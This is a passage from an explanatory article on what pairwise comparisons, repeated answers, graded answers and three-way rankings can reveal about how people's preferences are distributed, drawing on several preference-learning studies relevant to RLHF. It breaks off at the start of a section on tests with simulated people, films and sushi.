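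The condition can't hold if the cuts cross and every region has at least a few people in it, because q is then in the interior of the shape. The condition is most useful when people agree so completely on some questions that some regions are empty.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An analyst can also report the range of shares that fit the answers, as Tatli and colleagues do for each region. A region's share can't be larger than the share on any side of a cut that contains it, so the smallest of those shares is an upper bound. For a lower bound, they take the share on each side that contains the region and subtract the upper bounds of all the other regions on that side. They keep the largest result, or zero if all the results are negative.

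In the 70/60 example, at most 40% of people prefer both A and D, because only 40% prefer D. At least 10% must prefer both, because 70% prefer A and at most 60% prefer both A and C.

| Preferences | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 30% | 60% |
| A and D | 10% | 40% |
| B and C | 0% | 30% |
| B and D | 0% | 30% |

These ranges are linked, so if 30% prefer A and C, then 40% must prefer A and D, 30% must prefer B and C, and nobody can prefer B and D. Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. A company that would launch a product if at least a quarter of people preferred both A and C could go ahead without knowing the exact share.

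Tatli and colleagues widen the bounds to allow for sampling error. With five pairs, 10,000 people per pair and 95% confidence, the upper bounds rise by 1.7 percentage points. The lower bounds fall by more, because the errors of all the regions on a side add up. If a side contains eight regions, the lower bound it gives falls by about 16 points. Many lower bounds will therefore be zero unless the samples are very large.

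Tatli and colleagues describe these as the tightest bounds possible without further information, which is true for two crossing cuts but not in general. In the example about reply length, their formulas put the share between 150 and 250 words at 45% to 70%, when it must be exactly 45%. A linear programme, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints, would avoid this. The analyst would use one to find the largest and smallest share of a region among all valid solutions to Hp = q.

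Researchers who study sales have used this approach for years. Suppose a retailer knows how often customers chose each product from the ranges it has offered, and wants to predict its revenue from a new range. Many distributions of customers' rankings would fit the sales records. *A Nonparametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data* (2009) finds the lowest expected revenue that any of these distributions gives. *Dynamic Data-Driven Estimation of Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2017) writes this calculation as a linear programme with constraints of the same form as Hp = q. It also points out that there may be no distribution that fits noisy data exactly. An analyst then has to allow some error in the fit.

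The comparisons can also put bounds on how many people have each option as their favourite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options and two possible populations. In the first, a third of people rank the options ABC, a third BAC and a third CAB. In the second, two-thirds rank them ABC and a third CBA. In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. But B is the favourite of a third of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

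People whose favourite is B will choose it over any other option, so their share of the population can't exceed B's lowest win rate, which is one third. The same reasoning limits A's share to two-thirds and C's to one third. Kim and colleagues use these limits to build a system that picks each option with probability proportional to its limit. Here it would pick A half of the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Whichever population is real, the probability of picking each option is then at least three-quarters of the share of people whose favourite it is.

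Kim and colleagues tested this on 100,000 simulated comparisons drawn from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The upper bounds on each film's share of fans averaged 18.9%. The true shares must average 5%, since the 20 of them add up to 100%, so the bounds rule out a lot but are nearly four times too high on average. The system still gave every film a probability at least 0.49 times its share of fans, while standard RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance. However, the system's win rate against a film picked at random was 60%, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. The worst case gets worse with more options. Kim and colleagues prove that, with 20 options, no method based on win rates can guarantee every favourite a probability of more than a tenth of its share of fans in all populations.

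### Choosing one answer by assuming smoothness

Tatli and colleagues also propose a way to get a single estimate. They expect people's ideals to be spread fairly smoothly, with neighbouring regions about equally crowded. They treat the regions as points in a network and link those that share a border. Their method then looks for shares that come close to solving Hp = q but also keep a penalty small:

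½‖Hp − q‖² + (λ/2) pᵀLp

The matrix L makes the penalty grow when regions differ in their density of people, and differences between nearby regions count more. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the best solution is unique whenever λ is above zero.

This solution is unique only because of the penalty; the answers contain no extra information. Suppose the company's two cuts make four regions of equal size, and people split evenly on both questions. Putting 25% of people in each region fits the answers perfectly and makes the penalty zero, so the method will always choose it. If the population really consists of two camps, this estimate puts half of the people in the wrong place, no matter how much data the company collects.

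When the answers leave the distribution of people uncertain, the method tends to spread them evenly across the space. But the outermost regions are unbounded, so an analyst has to draw a box around the space before measuring their size. A larger box makes the outer regions larger, and the method then tends to put more people in them. Tatli and colleagues also try a simpler penalty, the sum of the squared shares, which favours equal numbers of people in every region, whatever its size. Switching penalties can change the estimate even when the data stay the same.

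They measure error by total variation distance, the share of people who would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. Their bound on it has two parts. One part reflects sampling error and shrinks as more people answer. The other comes from the penalty and doesn't shrink:

(λ/2) × √N × ‖R⁻¹‖² × ‖L‖ × ‖p − α‖

Here, N is the number of regions, α lists the share each region would have if people were spread evenly, and R is a matrix with RᵀR = HᵀH + λL. This part is zero only if people are spread evenly.

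A smaller λ doesn't solve the problem. When cuts cross, some changes to p have no effect on Hp, so only the penalty limits them. This makes ‖R⁻¹‖² at least 1/(λ‖L‖). The λ cancels, and the bound can never be lower than ½√N‖p − α‖. That is also the usual limit on the error from ignoring the answers and guessing that people are spread evenly. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the method does better than such a guess, though it may well do so in practice because it takes account of the share of people on each side of every cut.

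### Experiments on simulated people, colours, shoes and films

In their simulations, Tatli and colleagues placed five options at random and drew people's ideals from four kinds of population: an even spread, one bell curve, and mixtures of two or three bell curves. They asked between 100 and 100,000 people about each pair when the options lay on a line, and between 10 and 10,000 in two dimensions. Some runs included noise, such as flipping 1%, 2% or 5% of the answers. On a line, the estimates improved as more people answered, as the theory predicts. The two-dimensional tests are easier for the method than they may look, because the even spread is exactly what the penalty favours, the bell curves are also smooth, and none of the populations had sharp boundaries between groups.

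Tatli and colleagues also compared their method with a mixture of Mallows models, which assumes a few types of people. Each type has a central ranking, and a person's own ranking becomes less likely the more it differs from that one. They fitted between two and six types with a method that Lu and Boutilier published in 2014. To convert the results into the share of people in each region, they put everyone of a given type into the one region that best matched the type's central ranking.

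That conversion puts the Mallows mixture at a disadvantage because it discards the variation within each type. With two types, the converted mixture can place people in at most two regions. If those regions actually contain 40% of people, the error is at least 60%, even if the original mixture describes people's rankings well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which assumption suits real populations better. Mixtures have identification problems too.

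The test on colours used data from 48 people who had each compared all 666 pairs of 37 colours. Other researchers had already used those answers to place the 48 people on a line. Tatli and colleagues chose five colours and their ten pairs, then drew between 100 and 100,000 people from the 48, with repeats. They wanted to recover how the 48 were distributed along the line. The shares are always identifiable on a line, so this tests how sampling error shrinks, but not what happens when several distributions fit the same answers.

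Tatli and colleagues showed pictures of five shoes to 6,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker answered 15 questions, which covered all ten pairs and repeated five of them. Workers typically took about 47 seconds and earned 15 cents. An earlier version of the study, reported in *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons* by Tatli, Chen and Korlakai Vinayak, used only 100 workers per pair.

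The researchers used the full sets of answers from 20% of the workers to estimate the true share of people in each region. They then tried to recover the same shares using one answer from each of the other 80%. That left about 960 workers per pair with five pairs, and 480 with all ten. At 95% confidence, sampling error alone adds about 8 percentage points to each upper bound in the ten-pair version.

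The "true" shares in this test also depend on the model. Tatli and colleagues placed the shoes in two dimensions by training an image classifier to recognise types of footwear and compressing its output. Two shoes are therefore close together if the classifier's outputs for them are similar, which may not be what matters to someone choosing between them. Some workers gave combinations of answers that didn't match any region. Tatli and colleagues assigned each of these workers to the region that matched the most answers, or split the worker equally between regions that tied. The "true" shares stayed stable across random subsets of the workers, but this doesn't show that the shoes were placed correctly.

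The last test used a map of 4,266 films, built from descriptions of their plots and other details, and a set of DC Comics superhero films. It turned reviewers' ratings into comparisons by assuming that a reviewer prefers whichever film they rated higher. Ties went to the film listed first, which could bias the results. The test used nine pairs with 50 reviewers each, so the standard error of each measured share could be as high as 7 percentage points.

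They used only one answer from each reviewer, so they had no true shares to compare the film estimates with. They could check the shoe estimates only because each of those workers had compared all ten pairs.

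## What a second answer from the same person adds

Suppose half of a population wants more detailed replies, the other half wants less detailed ones, and nobody cares about warmth. In a second population, half want warmer replies, half want cooler ones, and nobody cares about detail. The two halves of each population have exactly opposite preferences, so with only one answer per person, every question splits evenly in both populations and we can't tell the populations apart.

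Two answers from each person can provide information that one answer doesn't. For example, we write each person's weights as (detail, warmth) and ask everyone the same two questions. In both questions, the first reply is one unit more detailed than the second. It is also half a unit warmer in question 1 and half a unit cooler in question 2.

| Weights | Question 1: (1, 0.5) | Question 2: (1, −0.5) |
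|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | First reply | First reply |
| (−1, 0) | Second reply | Second reply |
| (0, 1) | First reply | Second reply |
| (0, −1) | Second reply | First reply |

People in the first population always give matching answers, and people in the second never do. Each question still splits 50/50 in both populations, so all of the new information is in how each person's answers pair up. A developer who stores the answers without recording which ones came from the same person loses that information.

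### Finding the average person from single answers

Ge and colleagues work out how much an analyst can learn from one, two or more answers per person. In their main model, a person with weights θ picks the first reply when θ·q is positive, where q is the difference between the two replies' features. Only the direction of q affects the choice, and Ge and colleagues assume the analyst can find a pair of replies whose q points in any given direction.

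To estimate the average person, we pick a direction q at random, with all directions equally likely, and ask one person that question. We record q if they choose the first reply and zero if they choose the second.

Imagine asking one person every possible question this way. The directions written down all lie within 90 degrees of θ. For each one that leans to one side of θ, another leans equally far to the opposite side, so the sideways parts cancel and the average points along θ itself:

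average of (answer × q) = c × θ

Here the answer is 1 or 0, and c depends only on the number of features, d:

c = Γ(d/2) / (2√π Γ((d+1)/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With two features, c is 1/π, or about 0.32. With ten, it is about 0.13.

Dividing by c turns a single answer into an unbiased estimate of a person's whole weight vector. The estimate is very inaccurate for any one person. With two features, it is either zero or a vector of length 3.14, when the true length is 1. But the errors cancel across people, so averaging the estimates from many people, with one answer each, gives the average weight vector. We can then calculate the average utility of any reply, because utility is linear in the weights.

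Getting within ε of the average vector with probability at least 1 − δ takes on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/δ) people. The estimator's variance implies that a typical error of 0.1 requires about 3,000 people when there are ten features, and about 1.3 million for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B.

### Why the spread needs two answers

Moments are averages of products of weights. The first moment is the average weight vector, and the second contains the average of each weight squared and of each pair of weights multiplied together. The first moment is zero in both populations above, but the average squared weight on detail is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

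The difference matters to anyone who cares about inequality. If a chatbot adds two units of detail to its replies, average utility doesn't change in either population. But in the first, half the people gain 2 and half lose 2, while in the second nobody gains or loses. Ge and colleagues consider a developer who maximises average utility minus some multiple of its standard deviation. That developer needs the second moment, which can't be estimated from one answer per person.

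An analyst cannot estimate the square of θ by squaring an estimate of θ from one answer. The directions a person would accept are mirror images of those they would reject, and squaring removes the sign, so the average of the squared estimates is the same for everybody.

A second answer to an independent random question gives a second unbiased estimate of the same person's weights, with an error unrelated to the first. Multiplying an entry of one estimate by an entry of the other therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the product of the corresponding weights. Averaging these products over people gives an estimate of the second moment of the weights. In the same way, k answers from each person give estimates of the first k moments.

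Estimating the second moment takes hardly more people than estimating the first, on the order of (d/ε²) log(d/δ). The guarantee for the developer's inequality-adjusted objective is weaker because it uses the standard deviation, and taking the square root of the variance magnifies small errors. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as many people for this objective, compared with four times for average utility.

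### Why two answers identify the whole distribution

Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person are enough to learn every moment of the preference distribution, and therefore the entire distribution, even though by this logic the third moment should take three answers, the fourth should take four, and so on.

With two features, people are points on a circle, and we can describe how crowded each part of the circle is by adding up waves. The first wave has one peak and one trough, the second has two of each, and so on. Spherical harmonics are the equivalent of these waves in more dimensions.

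The answers to a single question show how many people are in one half of the circle. In an odd-numbered wave, every peak is opposite a trough, so the count changes as the question rotates and the analyst can work out the size of the wave. In an even-numbered wave, every peak is opposite another peak, so every half of the circle has the same share of the wave and the analyst can't detect it from one answer per person. This is the same cancellation that Gautier and Kitamura found between people with exactly opposite weights.

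A second answer from the same person makes it possible to estimate every even moment, because any even-degree product of weights can be split into two odd-degree products. For example, the fourth power of a weight is the weight times its cube. One answer gives an unbiased estimate of the person's weight, the other gives an unbiased estimate of its cube, and multiplying the two gives an unbiased estimate of the fourth power.

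| Quantity | Answers per person | Number of people sufficient, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| First moment | 1 | (d/ε²) log(1/δ) |
| kth moment | k | (2π)^k × k × d^⌈k/2⌉ / ε² × log(d/δ) |
| kth moment | 2 | k × (d+1)^(3k+2) / ε² × log(d/δ) |

The brackets around k/2 mean rounding up. With ten features, the terms in d and k for the fourth moment come to about 600,000 when each person gives four answers and about 1.5 quadrillion when each gives two. These are upper bounds, and better methods might need far fewer people, but the theorem does not show that two answers per person are enough to map a population in practice.

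Some decisions also need many moments. Suppose a company wants to release several versions of a chatbot and let people use whichever they like best. Ge and colleagues show that the company can choose a nearly optimal set from the first k moments, where k is of order Bd/ε, B is the largest utility anyone can have, d is the number of features and ε is the error. With ten features, B = 1 and an error of 0.1, their formula gives 200 moments. The second moment alone would help the company see whether tastes in length and tone are correlated, but it might not be enough to pick the best versions.

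### One graded answer

Many preference datasets also record whether a rater prefers a reply strongly or slightly. Ge and colleagues model a graded question as a yes-or-no question with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A person says yes, meaning they prefer the first reply by at least τ, when θ·q ≥ τ.

With τ at 0.5, one graded question per person separates the two populations at the start of this section. If the first reply is one unit more detailed than the second and equally warm, half of the first population strongly prefers it and nobody in the second does. The answers of people with opposite weights no longer cancel out, because two such people give one yes and one no if their preferences are strong, but two nos if they are weak.

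Ge and colleagues prove that one graded answer from each person identifies the whole distribution for almost every threshold. The exceptions are blind spots, where some wave in the distribution has no effect on the answers. With two features, 0.5 is a blind spot. At that threshold, people strongly prefer the first reply when their weights are within 60 degrees of the question. If a population consists of three equal camps spaced 120 degrees apart, exactly one camp is within that range whatever the question, so a third of people always strongly prefer the first reply. Rotating all three camps by the same angle changes everyone's preferences without changing that share.

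Any threshold between 0 and 1 identifies the first two moments, so the blind spots affect only finer detail. But a threshold near a blind spot would make the estimates very sensitive to sampling error, and Ge and colleagues give no bound on how many people must answer graded questions. The method also assumes that "strongly" means the same threshold for everyone. If one camp uses the word more freely than another, the analyst will mistake a difference in language for a difference in preferences. The analyst also has to control both the size and the direction of the difference between the replies.

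### Adding noise to the answers

So far, we have assumed that people always choose the reply they value more. In an appendix, Ge and colleagues instead assume that people choose it with a probability given by a curve such as the logistic one in the Bradley-Terry model. The same symmetry argument applies, so the average of the answer multiplied by the direction still points along θ, but the constant is smaller. With two features, it falls from 0.32 to 0.12 under Bradley-Terry, and estimating the average vector takes at least seven times as many people.

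The appendix also states that two noisy answers identify the whole distribution, but its only proof is a brief reference to the properties of harmonics. The claim can't hold for every curve the appendix permits. Suppose a person picks the first reply with probability (1 + θ·q)/2. The probability of any pair of answers then depends only on products of at most two weights, so pairs of answers contain no information about the third or higher moments.

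Bradley-Terry avoids this problem because its curve is nonlinear, but the curve is nearly straight when utility gaps are at most 1. With two features, the third wave in the distribution has an effect on the answers about 46 times smaller than it would have without noise. Measuring it equally well would take roughly 2,000 times as many people.

### How many repeats does a ranking need?

Aiyer and Shao also assume Bradley-Terry noise, but they drop the linear structure. A person's utilities for different chatbots can be any numbers between 0 and 1 and change arbitrarily from task to task. They want to rank the chatbots by average utility, and ask how many times each person has to compare the same two chatbots on the same task. They assume that the comparisons are independent given that person's utilities for the task, and that the analyst knows β, the constant that determines how consistently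 people choose.

Suppose 34% of people prefer chatbot A to B by 1 unit of utility, and 66% prefer B to A by 0.49 units. A's average utility is then 0.017 higher than B's. But with β at 1, A wins only 49.9% of single comparisons, so ranking the chatbots by their win rates would wrongly put B first.

The obvious way to use repeated answers can underestimate a group's average utility gap. The analyst would use the log-odds of how often each person chose A to estimate that person's gap, cap the estimates at 1 and −1 because no true gap can lie outside that range, and average them. In a group whose true gap is 1, the average will be too low, because some people will happen to choose A less often than expected and get estimates below 1, while the cap stops those who choose it more often from getting estimates above 1.

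With four comparisons each, people whose true gap is 1 get an average estimate of 0.64, and people whose true gap is −0.49 get −0.35. The first group's estimate shrinks more toward zero, so the combined average favours B by 0.014. Correcting this takes more repeats from each person rather than more people. The correction is slow because the bias for people at the cap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of repeats. To separate two chatbots whose average utilities differ by Δ, this method needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats from each person.

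### The harmonic correction

A better method starts from a series for the log-odds. If p is the chance that a person picks A, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ...

In each term, p^k is the chance that A wins k comparisons in a row, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that B does. With r repeats, an analyst can estimate the first r terms without bias from how often each chatbot wins all of the first k comparisons.

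Averaging over the possible orders of wins and losses gives an even simpler formula. If A wins W of the r comparisons, the estimated gap is

(H(W) − H(r − W)) / β

where H(n) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, and H(0) is 0. With four comparisons and β at 1, three wins give an estimate of 0.83 and four wins give 2.08. No individual can have a gap of 2.08, but allowing impossible estimates is what keeps the average close to the truth. In the 34/66 population, four comparisons per person now favour A by 0.002, and twelve favour A by 0.015, close to the true 0.017.

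The remaining bias comes from the terms after the rth, which shrink exponentially, so the method needs only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats per person. When β = 1, halving Δ takes about two more repeats instead of four times as many.

A second correction keeps the cap but replaces each capped estimate with a number from a table, chosen so that the averages are nearly right. It also needs on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, but its guarantee requires more people than the harmonic method's.

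### Most people need only one or two repeats

The third method adapts Russian roulette, a technique from physics simulations. It draws a random number of comparisons for each person, with larger numbers less likely. Few people reach the later terms of the series, so the method gives those terms extra weight. The average has exactly the same bias as the harmonic method with the same maximum number of repeats, but each person makes only a constant number of comparisons on average, about two when β is 1.

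The maximum still has to grow with log(1/Δ), so setting it requires some idea of how small Δ is. Aiyer and Shao also give a version with no maximum, which doesn't require knowing Δ but could leave an unlucky person with a very long series of questions.

Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can always determine a population's average utility if the number of answers per person has a fixed maximum, r. Given a person's p, the probability of any sequence of r answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most r. The distribution of answers across the population therefore depends only on the first r moments of p. But the average utility is the average log-odds of p, and log-odds is not a polynomial in p, so two populations can share those r moments and have different average utilities.

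For any r, Aiyer and Shao construct two mirror-image populations whose average utilities favour opposite options but which give the same distribution of answers up to r repeats. For example, when r is 1, suppose 34.2% of people in the first population prefer A by 1 and 65.8% prefer B by 0.49, and the second population is the same with A and B swapped. Every comparison splits evenly in both, but average utility favours A by 0.02 in the first and B by 0.02 in the second. The gap that can go undetected after r repeats shrinks exponentially with r, so the number of repeats needed for a gap of Δ grows at least as fast as log(1/Δ).

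Both bounds assume a fixed β, and their constants depend heavily on it. With β at 4.6, as in the earlier distortion examples, the harmonic method's guarantee requires about 69 more repeats each time Δ halves, while the lower bound implies only three or four more. The number of repeats needed grows logarithmically in 1/Δ, but for fairly consistent people it could fall anywhere in a wide range.

### Tests on simulated and Arena-based populations

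Aiyer and Shao first tested the methods on five imaginary chatbots, with β at 1. They kept each chatbot's average utility fixed while changing how much people disagreed. With Δ at 0.015, one comparison per person was enough for the naive method until disagreement reached 80% of its maximum in the test. Beyond that, the method needed hundreds per person.

The next table shows the smallest number of repeats, among those tried, that produces the right ranking when disagreement is at its maximum and the number of people is unlimited.

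| Δ | Naive | Harmonic | Roulette: maximum | Roulette: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 12 | 2.2 |

For a more realistic test, they sorted prompts from an Arena dataset into 30 clusters and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each. They used the scores of five real chatbots to set how utilities varied between clusters, but shifted the utilities so that the chatbots' averages were evenly spaced, with Δ at 0.005. They then changed how common each cluster was to make the naive method perform as badly as possible, while keeping every chatbot's average the same.

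A single comparison put the chatbots in the right order when the clusters had their real frequencies, and it still did when Aiyer and Shao moved the frequencies 80% of the way to the worst case. At 90%, the naive method needed 96 repeats and the harmonic method four. This suggests that differences between topics on Arena may not be enough to reverse a ranking. It is weaker evidence about differences between people, because each cluster's scores come from one model fitted to everyone who voted in it.

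A method that gets the order right with unlimited data can still get it wrong with a realistic sample. In the hardest Arena-based population, with 32 comparisons per person, the harmonic method recovered the full ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 combinations of person and task, and in 99.95% with a million. The roulette method recovered it in 64% with a million combinations, but used only about 2.3 million comparisons in total, while the harmonic method used 3.2 million to reach 60%. The roulette method therefore needs fewer repeats per person but many more people.

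Recruiting more people may be better than asking each person the same question repeatedly. It's easier to recruit another person than to get 32 independent answers to the same question from one, because people remember what they said last time. Showing them new replies from the same two chatbots would help, but the variation between those replies would then add to the noise.

### Can one answer each recover average utility or not?

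Ge and colleagues recover average utility from one answer per person, even with Bradley-Terry noise. Under different assumptions, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can do this, and Aiyer and Shao start from that result.

| | Ge and colleagues | Gölz and colleagues | Aiyer and Shao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Linear in features, all weight vectors the same length | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 1, for each task |
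| Noise | None in the main version, Bradley-Terry in the appendix | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry |
| Questions | Any direction | Pairs from a fixed set | Repeats of pairs from a fixed set |
| Answers needed for average utility | One | More than one | Order log(1/Δ) in the worst case |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved their impossibility result for people who always choose the option they value more, and Ge and colleagues get their positive result with and without noise, so noise doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

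The length of the weight vectors can change the sign of the average. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of 1 on detail and 40% have a weight of −3, so the average is −0.6. If people always choose the reply they value more, they would give the same answers with weights of 1 and −1, so the method of Ge and colleagues would return an average of 0.2. Fixing the length at one amounts to assuming that everyone cares equally strongly overall and differs only in what they care about.

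Under Bradley-Terry, the length of a person's weight vector affects their answers, but less than proportionally. With two features and questions of size one, someone whose weights are five times as long counts only about 2.5 times as much in the average. If 80% of a population have weights of (1, 0) and 20% have (−5, 0), the estimate therefore favours more detail, although average utility favours less.

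*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) finds the same bias in the ordinary pooled Bradley-Terry model. If utilities are linear and the feature differences in the questions follow a normal distribution, the model recovers a weighted average of people's preference weights, in which each person counts in proportion to how unpredictable their answers are. Someone with strong preferences gives predictable answers and so counts for less than they should. If everyone's weight vectors have the same length and the questions are spread evenly in all directions, everyone counts equally and the pooled model finds the right direction.

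### The choice of questions also matters

Equal lengths aren't enough if the analyst can ask only a few questions. Suppose 40% of people pick A over B. They might care only about the difference between A and B and prefer A by 1, while the other 60% care mostly about something else and prefer B by only 0.2. Average utility then favours A by 0.28. If instead the 40% preferred A by 0.2 and the 60% preferred B by 1, it would favour B by 0.52. Everyone's weights could have length one in both cases, and the answers to this one question would be the same.

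Equal vector lengths alone don't rule out any population with bounded utilities. We can take any such population, including the ones Gölz and colleagues use in their proof, and add an imaginary feature that is the same in every option. We then give each person just enough weight on that feature to bring their vector up to a common length. Nobody's choices change, because the options don't differ on the feature. The population now fits the model of Ge and colleagues, except for the questions people are asked.

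Unlike Gölz and colleagues, Ge and colleagues can ask people to trade the other features off against this one. Someone with a strong preference for B would need more of the extra feature to give it up than someone with a mild preference would. Those trade-offs reveal how strong a preference is compared with everything else the person cares about, and the equal lengths make the strengths comparable between people. A developer choosing between existing replies may not be able to vary whatever people care about more. Ge and colleagues leave open what an analyst can learn from a limited range of questions.

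In theory, comparing very similar replies can also recover the average, because Bradley-Terry win rates follow average utility when the gaps are small. This works even if people's weights have different lengths. But in the 80/20 population above, if the replies differ by a tenth of a unit, the win rate is so close to half that it would take about 50,000 people to be fairly confident which side of half it is on. Smaller differences would require far more people.

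Aouad and colleagues take a third approach by assuming that utility gaps are spread symmetrically around their average. This holds for a bell curve but not for the 80/20 population. Under symmetry, the option with the higher average utility wins more than half of single comparisons, whatever the lengths of the weight vectors. They search for the utility function that agrees with the most answers, ignoring how lopsided each win rate is.

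They tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without making the preferences symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63 degrees with the ordinary pooled model to 41 degrees, and the model disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, down from 12%. That is a useful gain from a small change to training that needs no identifiers, but an error of 41 degrees is still large.

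If none of these assumptions is plausible, a developer needs both more answers from each person and a method that takes into account which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that even with two or more comparisons per person, their limit on average utility applies to RLHF, Nash learning and any other method that rarely picks an option that loses a majority vote against every other option. In the population they use for the proof, that option has the highest average utility because a few people value it enormously.

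## Why choices among three options carry more information

The company that asked about length and tone could learn how the two tastes combine by asking each person a single question, if it offered three replies instead of two. Suppose it shows everyone a short, neutral reply, a short, warm one and a detailed, neutral one, and asks for their favourite. If there are two camps, half of people choose the short, neutral reply. The other half want a detailed, warm reply, which isn't available, so they pick one of the other two, each of which has one quality they like. If there are four equal groups, only a quarter choose the short, neutral reply.

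| Favourite | Two camps | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Short, neutral | 50% | 25% |
| Short, warm | 25% | 37.5% |
| Detailed, neutral | 25% | 37.5% |

These figures assume that everyone cares equally about length and tone and chooses at random between replies they like equally. A choice between any two of the three replies would split both populations evenly.

Someone who picks the short, neutral reply from the three prefers it to both of the others. If different people compare it with each of the others, the share who prefer it to both could again be anything from zero to 50%. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) develops ways to estimate such bounds for predicting choices from a set of options that nobody has yet been offered.

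Two comparisons known to come from the same person would also narrow this down, but a choice among three options contains that link in a single answer, so anonymizing the data doesn't remove it.

### Red buses and blue buses

The usual way to extend the Bradley-Terry model to three options is the multinomial logit, or logit for short:

P(A first) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + exp(u(C)))

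Under this formula, the ratio of A's share to B's is the same whether or not C is available, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem this causes with an example about buses, which they trace to the economist Gerard Debreu.

Suppose half of a town's passengers prefer blue buses to red ones. Two companies run red buses, and passengers are evenly split over which of the two they prefer. Every pair of options then splits evenly, so the logit gives all three buses the same utility and predicts that a third of passengers will choose each. That would put two-thirds of passengers on red buses. But half of all passengers prefer blue, so half would take the blue bus and the rest would be divided between the red companies.

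The logit fails here because it treats the randomness in each option's utility as independent, but people who like one red bus tend to like the other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study the correlated probit model, in which a person's utilities for n options are drawn from a multivariate normal distribution. The mean, μ, lists the average utility of each option. The covariance matrix, Σ, describes how much each utility varies and which utilities rise and fall together.

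Gabriele Farina, who worked on the study, explains in MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* that the draw covers both differences between people and changes in one person's preferences over time. A correlation in Σ is therefore not necessarily a lasting feature of the population.

### What pairs leave out

If all options have the same average utility, the gap between any two follows a bell curve centred on zero. Each option then wins half of its comparisons whatever Σ is, so pairwise answers contain no information about correlations.

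Choices among three do. With equal averages, the share of people who put the blue bus first is

P(blue first) = 1/2 − arccos(ρ) / (2π)

where ρ is the correlation between blue's lead over one red bus and its lead over the other. Suppose the three utilities have equal variances and blue is independent of both reds. If the reds have correlation r with each other, ρ is (1 + r)/2.

| Correlation between the red buses | Blue's share of each pair | Blue's share among three |
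|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38.5% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

When average utilities differ, each pair supplies one number:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the gap between A and B. An average gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same 69% win rate as an average gap of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. With n options, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the model has n − 2 more unknowns than pairs. For ten options, there are 45 win rates and 53 unknowns. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of μ and Σ always fit the same win rates.

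That count leaves out the overall level and scale of utilities, which choices cannot reveal in this model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues therefore make each person's utilities add up to zero and fix the total variance. A positive correlation between two options then means people who like one more than their own average tend to like the other more than that average too.

### How three-way answers identify the correlations

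The proof starts with three options, A, B and C. Applying the inverse of the curve Φ to each pair's win rate gives the average gap between the two options divided by the gap's standard deviation. With these ratios fixed, the share of people who prefer A to both B and C always increases with the correlation between A's lead over B and its lead over C, so only one correlation can produce the observed share.

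We still need the standard deviations. Each gap can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to the correlation between the two gaps. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C, so the three arrows form a triangle. The correlations give the triangle's angles, which determine the ratios between the standard deviations but not their absolute size. With more than three options, joining triangles that share a side puts all the standard deviations on one scale.

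This argument uses each person's full ranking of the three options. Favourites alone aren't enough if there are only three options in total, because their shares supply two independent numbers and the model has four unknowns. Pairwise win rates can make up the difference:

P(A, then B, then C) = P(B over C) − P(B first among the three)

This works because everyone who prefers B to C either puts B first or ranks the options A, B, C. The two shares on the right can come from different people, so a developer with a large set of pairwise comparisons could add some choices among three options instead of starting again. MIT News reports that this combination gives the same information as rankings.

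### How many rankings it takes

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates every entry of μ and Σ to within ε from a number of rankings of order

n² / ε² × 1/γ²⁴

multiplied by some logarithmic factors. γ is the smallest share of people who hold any particular order of any three options. If hardly anyone ranks C above A and B, an analyst sees too few such answers to learn much from them.

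Three options have six possible orders, so γ can't be above one-sixth. Even at that value, 1/γ²⁴ is about 5 quintillion. The bound shows that the number of rankings needn't grow exponentially with the number of options, but a developer can't use it to decide how many people to recruit.

The lower bound gives a better idea of how many rankings are needed. If some pair of options appears together in fewer than about log(1/δ)/(4ε²) rankings, then for some population the estimate of Σ will be off by at least ε/4 with probability at least δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is about 300 rankings per pair. Each ranking covers three pairs, so ten options need at least 4,500 rankings and 1,000 options need about 50 million. Collecting enough rankings is therefore practical for a menu but not for all the replies a chatbot could write.

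### Tests on simulated people, films and sushi

To test the model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues took six options that a person had ranked, revealed the order of four, and predicted which of the other two the person preferred. A model that captures the correlations can use that order to make the prediction, while the logit can't. The table gives median accuracy on simulated populations.

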